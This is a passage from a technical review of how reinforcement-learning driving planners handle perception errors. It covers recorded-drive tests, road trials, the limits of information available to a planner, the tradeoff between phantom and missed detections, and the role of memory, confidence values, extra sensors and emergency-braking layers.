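Unfamiliar streets lowered CaRL's score more than the noise did. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenes, many with dense pedestrian and bicycle traffic. Without any noise, CaRL scored 72.57 in these scenes, about 21 points below its usual nuPlan score, even though the benchmark applied more lenient limits. The strongest drifting noise lowered its score by another 4 points. The next best planner, PDM-Closed, scored 48.07 without noise. A planner that copes well with disturbances can therefore still drive badly in a new city, even with a perfect object list.

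### Real detections on recorded drives

Recorded drives can safely expose a planner to real perception errors. Turlej proposes such a test as future work, because trying the planner in public traffic would be dangerous and would have to meet strict formal requirements. At each moment of a recording, the test compares the planner's responses to two object lists, one from the car's perception system and one that people labelled by hand. The test is open-loop, meaning that the planner's output doesn't move the car.

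*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, from 2020, gives a formal version, though *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) uses it to judge the detector instead of the planner. A network trained on recorded human driving predicts where the car will be at quarter-second intervals over almost four seconds. The score is

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

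where x is the car's future position, the sum runs over the future moments, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose that with the true list the network gives a 90% probability to stopping at a crossing and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the divergence at that moment is 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car that has no effect on the plan, it is zero.

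This test could reveal which real errors still change the decisions of a planner trained on perception errors. Running Turlej's three planners on the same recordings would show how often each swerves for a phantom or fails to brake for a car the detector missed. It would also show whether the best of them had learned to ignore only the simulator's phantoms.

However, a small difference between the two responses doesn't by itself mean the planner is safe, since a planner that never moved would get a perfect score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. To compare two planners, researchers would also need to check that each responds correctly to the true list.

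As in SCENGE's test on real images, the recording stays the same whatever the planner does, so it also doesn't show how differences add up. If an error makes the planner brake 0.2 m/s² too gently, the two responses look almost the same, but after five seconds the car would be 2.5 metres closer to the one in front. Braking 3 m/s² too hard for a tenth of a second looks like a much larger error, but it would change the speed by only 0.3 m/s.

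*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a planner whose training reward depended only on its planned trajectories. The planner succeeded in 78.1% of closed-loop runs, in which each plan affected the next, compared with 82.2% for the publicly released model. Its plans contained a small offset, which the car repeated every time it replanned. When training also updated the car's motion after each plan, the success rate rose to 95.2%.

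Open-loop results can still be informative. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that a planner-based measure had a correlation of 0.78 with driving scores in closed-loop simulation, and that ordinary detection scores correlated more strongly. Detection scores may rank typical detectors well but miss the rare error sequences that Sadeghi and colleagues searched for. The link between open-loop and closed-loop results can also differ between planners. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) retrained two camera-based planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on generated near-collisions. SparseDrive's collision rate in a separate closed-loop test fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed loop.

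*DriveZero* partly compares true and camera-based input on recorded scenes. On the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores short plans, its reinforcement-learning planner received the true objects and scored 95.8. A camera-based planner trained to copy it scored 94.8. The score for avoiding collisions fell from 99.8 to 99.0, so the camera-based planner lost five times as many points to collisions. The two planners differ in design as well as input, and neither result measures the effect of training on perception errors.

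These tests also depend on accurate labels. If a van hid a pedestrian from every sensor, the people labelling the recording may have missed the pedestrian too. Neither list would then include the pedestrian, and the test would count a dangerous omission as correct perception.

### On real vehicles

Very few reinforcement-learning planners have been tested outside simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the vast majority of studies had no real-world test, and *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that direct deployment of policies built on foundation models is still very limited on full-size vehicles.

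*DriveZero* reports that Xiaomi's engineers trained a reinforcement-learning planner to handle perception errors and deployed it on a small fleet of cars. During training, the planner usually received automatically labelled ground truth, but the engineers mixed in recorded output from the cars' own perception system and randomized the simulation extensively. On the road, the cars' detection and mapping software supplied the object list and lanes. In a demonstration in public traffic on a crowded urban road, the planner itself controlled the car.

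Recorded output is attractive for training because it contains the errors of the system the planner will depend on. If the engineers kept successive updates together, the errors also last for realistic lengths of time. But each recording only covers the path the recorded car took. If the simulated car changes lanes, it might have a clear view of a vehicle that a lorry hid in the recording. *DriveZero* doesn't explain how the training handles this mismatch.

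The published version of the planner receives four earlier observations along with the current one. They cover only 0.8 seconds, less than half the average dropout duration in Turlej's model.

The demonstration shows that such a planner can drive in real traffic, but not how safely. *DriveZero* gives no distance, number of interventions or collision rate for the fleet, and no comparison with a planner trained without the recorded errors. A short demonstration would reveal little about safety anyway, because a planner that failed once every 41 kilometres, as Turlej's did in simulation, would have an 89% chance of completing a five-kilometre drive without failing.

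*MILER* (2026) describes a closed-track test in more detail. Its planner trained with PPO on a billion simulated samples, then drove two real vehicles three times each around a 3-kilometre course with hairpin bends, stretches of gravel and tall grass, and obstacles such as trees, containers and construction barriers. One vehicle drove on a dry day and the other on a rainy evening. Neither needed human intervention in 18 kilometres total, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one intervention every 6 kilometres. The listed obstacles were also all stationary, so the test provides little evidence about how the planner handles cars that disappear from the object list while moving.

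Tests on smaller vehicles provide more evidence about control than about perception. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* trained a planner entirely in simulation, then used it to drive a small-scale racing car around a 17-metre track. Its best lap was 0.286 seconds faster than an expert human's. As in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, the main difficulty was predicting how the car would move.

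Another approach is to make real perception resemble what the planner saw in training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) starts with a planner that drives from simplified computer images. It then freezes the planning part and trains the perception part on pairs of real and simplified images of the same scene, so that both images produce similar internal signals and similar plans. This could reduce the number of unfamiliar errors that reach the planner, but it doesn't teach the planner to handle those that remain.

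A search found no road tests comparing a planner trained on perception errors with an otherwise identical one trained on ground truth, using the same car and detector. A closed track would be a practical place to start. The car could approach a soft dummy vehicle while test software deleted the dummy from the car's object list for a set time. If the failure rates differed as much as in Turlej's simulation (3% and 27%), about 40 runs per planner would usually be enough to detect the difference.

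## What a planner cannot recover when perception fails

Even a planner whose training carries over perfectly to a real car can act only on the information it receives. The sufficiency premise is that faulty input still contains enough information for a safe choice. Whether this is true depends on how long an error lasts, how fast the car is going and what other information the planner has.

### Two roads that look the same

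Let h be everything the planner has received so far, together with its own past actions. Suppose h fits two roads. On road A the lane ahead is empty, and on road B it contains a slow car that perception has never reported. If p is the probability of road B given h, the expected loss from an action a is

L(a) = (1 − p) L_A(a) + p L_B(a)

where L_A and L_B are the losses on each road. Training can find the action with the smallest expected loss, but it cannot make the action depend on the road, because h is the same on both. Choosing at random doesn't help. A policy that brakes half the time still hits the hidden car in the other half, and it brakes for nothing on half of the empty roads.

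Ordinary training minimizes this sum, and the simulator's error rates determine p. Worst-case training minimizes the larger of L_A(a) and L_B(a), so the planner drives as if the hidden car were there. For errors the simulator never produces, such as map faults, training in effect sets p to zero.

More memory or computation cannot remove the limit. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) summarizes the standard theory that the planner needs only the belief, the probability of each possible state given all past observations and actions. A recurrent network learns to approximate this belief. A planner with a perfect belief would have the exact value of p but still could not determine which road it was on.

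### A car that appears two seconds late

Suppose a planner controls a car that is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Another car is 40 metres ahead, travelling at 10 m/s, and perception reports it only after two seconds. The gap closes by 30 metres in that time, and braking to match the other car's speed would take another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. The total is about 49 metres, more than the 40 available, so the planner's car hits the other car at a relative speed of about 10 m/s. Steering instead of braking, at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², would move the planner's car only 0.9 metres, about half a car's width, in the remaining two-thirds of a second.

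The planner could have avoided the collision by braking alone only if it had already been driving more slowly. The highest safe speed v satisfies

(v − 10)T + (v − 10)²/(2 × 6) = 40

where T is the time for which the car goes unreported.

| Time unreported | Highest safe speed | Result at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 31.9 m/s | No collision |
| 1 s | 26.7 m/s | No collision |
| 2 s | 23.0 m/s | Collision after the car appears |
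| 3 s | 20.4 m/s | Collision before the car appears |
| 4 s | 18.5 m/s | Collision before the car appears |

Training on late detections can teach the planner to drive at 23 m/s. But it has to drive at that speed whenever a hidden car is possible, including on every empty road that looks the same. This adds about six minutes over 100 kilometres. CARRL's planner similarly drove 15% slower than PPO even without attacks. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the extreme case of such caution, the "freezing robot problem", among the results of balancing safety and progress badly.

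*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a hazard appears too late to avoid. Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles were added to recorded Waymo scenes so that each emerged from behind an obstruction at a chosen time. A search program then tried up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres. It labelled a scene "reactive" if the car could avoid the hazard by starting a manoeuvre after it became visible, and "anticipatory" if the car had to start earlier, as though the obstruction were transparent. The program had access to everyone else's future movements, so a real planner may fail in some scenes where the search found a successful manoeuvre.

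Most of the crashes examined this way were avoidable. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed had 56 crashes that disappeared when it could see through the obstruction. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the hazard appeared, so the planner had sufficient input but responded badly. In 20, the program found a safe manoeuvre only with earlier visibility. However, there was often little time to react. Delaying the response by half a second left no safe manoeuvre in 106 of 484 reactive scenes.

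Training helped in the reactive scenes. When Ma, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a learned planner, LatentDriver, on the safe manoeuvres as well as ordinary drives, it hit the hazard in 23.7% of tests, compared with 78.4% after fine-tuning on ordinary drives alone. It also drove more slowly when no hazard was present, covering 58.4 metres in eight seconds instead of 71.1. Slower driving doesn't explain the whole gain, because collisions still fell by 35 percentage points in tests where the planner trained on both travelled at least as far as the one trained on ordinary drives alone. The fine-tuning used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that training can correct poor responses when the planner has the information it needs.

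In the anticipatory scenes, the main protection was driving slowly beforehand. A standard car-following program hit the pedestrian in every such test, while a slower version did so in 11.6%. With no pedestrian present, the slower version typically covered 23.9 metres in four seconds, against 40.9 for the standard one. The slower version may often have prevented a collision by avoiding the encounter altogether. By a stricter measure, which excludes runs where the car arrived late or never triggered the pedestrian's movement, it succeeded in only 6.1% of tests.

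### Missed cars and phantoms

A planner that has learned to brake for a car that suddenly appears will also brake for a phantom car and risk being hit from behind. Suppose the planner loses 1,000 points for hitting a real car and 20 for braking hard for nothing. If p is the probability that the reported car is real, ignoring it loses 1,000p points on average, and braking loses 20(1 − p), assuming that braking in time prevents the crash.

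| Probability that the car is real | Average cost of ignoring it | Average cost of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 19.9 |
| 2% | 20 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 100 | 18 |
| 50% | 500 | 10 |

If hitting a car carries a penalty of 1,000 points and braking for nothing carries a penalty of 20, braking is the better choice when the chance that a detection is real exceeds 20/1,020, or about 2%. With a lorry close behind, the penalty for braking for nothing might be 200 points, which raises the threshold to about 17%. A planner that weighed these penalties correctly would then ignore a detection with a 10% chance of being real, and one time in ten it would hit a car.

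The planner could instead wait to see whether the detection lasts. Suppose 1% of sudden detections are real. If phantoms last for only one update, as in Turlej's independent noise, waiting a tenth of a second removes them. If half of the phantoms last longer than 0.5 seconds, waiting 0.5 seconds raises the probability that the car is real to only 2%. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the gap also shrinks by 7.5 metres during that wait. A planner that brakes at once can avoid a real car first reported 22 metres ahead. If it waits 0.5 seconds, only 14.5 metres remain, and it hits the car at a relative speed of 7 m/s. A planner trained to discount brief detections will therefore also discount some real cars.

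If the error model's error rates are wrong, the planner can also learn the wrong balance between braking for detections and ignoring them. Suppose 5% of sudden detections on the road are real, but the simulator produces phantoms five times as often as the car's perception system does. Then only about 1% of sudden detections in training are real. With the costs in the table, the planner learns to ignore detections for which it should brake.

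*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) illustrates the tradeoff between preventing collisions and avoiding unnecessary braking. The first version of its braking rule would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 simulated front collisions. It would also have braked in 29 of 46 runs that needed no braking, mostly for parked cars whose outlines in the image overlapped the planned path. The system was entered in a competition that did not penalize being hit from behind, so the scoring favoured this caution. A reinforcement-learning reward with the same omission would teach a planner to brake for nonexistent obstacles.

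*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system that uses a camera to check possible obstacles detected by radar. The system braked in all 33 staged threats, but also in all three sessions without a threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Raising the confirmation threshold should reduce false braking, but it could also make the system miss real obstacles.

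### Memory of earlier updates

Memory helps only if the two roads looked different at some earlier moment. If the perception system detected the slow car 70 metres ahead and then lost it, a planner with memory can estimate that the gap is about 40 metres two seconds later.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows how losing track of a vehicle can lead to a collision. In simulated motorway driving, the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds later than usual. The cars collided in 27.3% of runs.

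How much history a planner needs depends on the task. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) found that about eight seconds was enough at all-way stops and four seconds in general driving. Both are longer than the average dropout in Turlej's model.

Using more history can also make a planner worse. In *MomADv2* (2026), a driving planner scored 89.9 when it used four of its past planning states, 88.2 with one and 87.7 with eight. *Not All History Helps* (2026) reports that a planner with selective memory had a collision rate 21.5% lower than that of an earlier planner with memory. These results come from general driving benchmarks, so they do not show how well memory compensates when a vehicle vanishes from the list.

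Memory also goes out of date. If the slow car brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it vanishes, it stops in less than two seconds, and the true gap is 28 metres when the planner expects 40. The planner has no memory of a car that perception has never reported.

### Confidence values

Perception software usually deletes detections whose confidence falls below a threshold, so the planner can't tell a doubtful detection from an empty road. If the software passes on the confidence, the planner can weigh a doubtful detection against the surrounding traffic. For a detection with a 10% chance of being a real car, it could brake on an open road but slow more gently with a lorry close behind. Bühler and colleagues' imitation planner used confidence values to drive past false detections.

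*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) carries uncertainty from perception through prediction to a planner that solves an optimization problem at each step. It had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Another planner that also allowed for uncertainty crashed in 10% of trials. That planner's solver sometimes found no solution, and repeating the last workable command then led to a collision. Because both planners accounted for uncertainty, the comparison is better evidence of how a planner should use it than of whether a planner needs to receive it.

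A confidence value is useful only if it reflects the danger. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that detection confidence explained 9.1% of the variation in risk among its robots, while distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. If the robots had kept a wider margin around objects detected with less confidence, they would have kept the smallest margin around the closest and most safety-critical class. A car that the detector misses has no confidence value.

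### The case for noise training

One argument for noise training is that errors in training lead a planner to use memory and confidence values, which help it little when the current object list is always right.

Research outside driving supports this. *SmoLSTM* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained by imitation tends to rely on the current observation even when it has a memory, because this reduces its training error fastest. SmoLSTM's training blanks out the entire observation in 15% of steps, so the policy has to act from memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a drone policy trained with PPO but without memory succeeded in only about 10% of runs with three other aircraft. A recurrent policy with the same training succeeded in more than 75% of runs at every stage and progressed to ten aircraft. Its memory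 retained information that was no longer in the current observation. Schott and colleagues also cite work in which recurrent networks limited the effect of errors in single observations.

This reply weakens any objection to noise training that relies on planners without memory, including Turlej's. A planner with memory might learn to keep braking for a car that vanishes, without driving any worse on roads where no car has vanished. For this to work, simulated errors have to last as long as real ones, and simulated confidence has to be wrong as often as the detector's. Learning can also fail, as it probably did when Grabowsky and colleagues gave their planner exact information about which cars were missing. And if the two roads have produced the same history and the same confidence values, noise training can still teach only a compromise.

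### More sensors and a second look

A second sensor can distinguish road situations that look identical to the first. If two sensors each miss 5% of cars independently, both miss the same car only 0.25% of the time. But if a van or heavy fog hides 2% of cars from both sensors, and the rest of each sensor's 5% is independent, both miss about 2.1% of cars, roughly eight times as many.

A car with two sensors also needs a rule for combining their detections. Accepting any object that either sensor reports reduces misses but adds phantom objects, and requiring both to agree does the reverse. Kaul and colleagues compared AB3DMOT, which uses lidar, with BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras. On nuScenes, BEVFusion reported 3,440 phantom cars and missed 3,865 real ones, while AB3DMOT reported 36,239 phantoms and missed 3,252 real cars. Both used the same confidence threshold, but their confidence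 values have different scales, so part of the difference may come from the threshold rather than the sensors.

A detector that combines data from several sensors can still miss a car for a long time. In one Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion had no matching detection for a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds. Kaul and colleagues count a detection more than 2 metres from the true position as a miss, so the planner might have received the car in the wrong position rather than no car at all.

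A perception system can also re-examine the image from its existing camera. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) places hypothetical objects around the car and finds where one would shift the planned path by more than half a metre. It then runs the detector again on those parts of the image. With PDM-Closed as the planner, this corrected 77% of the plans that were wrong after a coarse first pass, while processing about 18% of the pixels. The method cannot help if the second pass also misses the object, or if something such as a van hides it from the camera.

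### Safety layers and emergency braking

A safety layer checks the planner's output and brakes if it predicts a collision. It can correct a planner that responds badly to a detected car. But if it reads the same object list as the planner, it has no more information about a missing car than the planner does. The late braking in *Failure Analysis* came from a safety controller of this kind. Schott and colleagues note that such methods require designers to already know the uncertainties and be able to measure them.

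A layer can also monitor the planner. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates collision risk and brakes when it is high, which reduced crashes in simulation. Across four planners, 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions involved objects that the planner had not detected. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

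An independent channel has its own sensor and can apply the brakes itself. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a lidar mounted low at the front of the car. The channel receives the planned path from the main system and monitors the area the car's body will pass through, over the car's stopping distance. The lidar scans ten times a second, and the channel usually brakes only after a hazard has persisted for two or three scans, so that a single noisy measurement does not stop the car.

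In simulated encounters with objects crossing the car's path, the channel braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%), with a false-alarm rate of 1.12%. The simulation supplied each object's position and speed with added noise, so the result reflects the braking rule and not the lidar's ability to detect the object. The channel also depends on the main system for the planned path.

Pan and colleagues tested speeds of 3 to 30 km/h, at which a car can stop within a few metres. In the example at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a second channel could prevent the collision if it detected the slow car and applied the brakes within 1.4 seconds. After that, braking at 6 m/s² can only reduce the impact speed.
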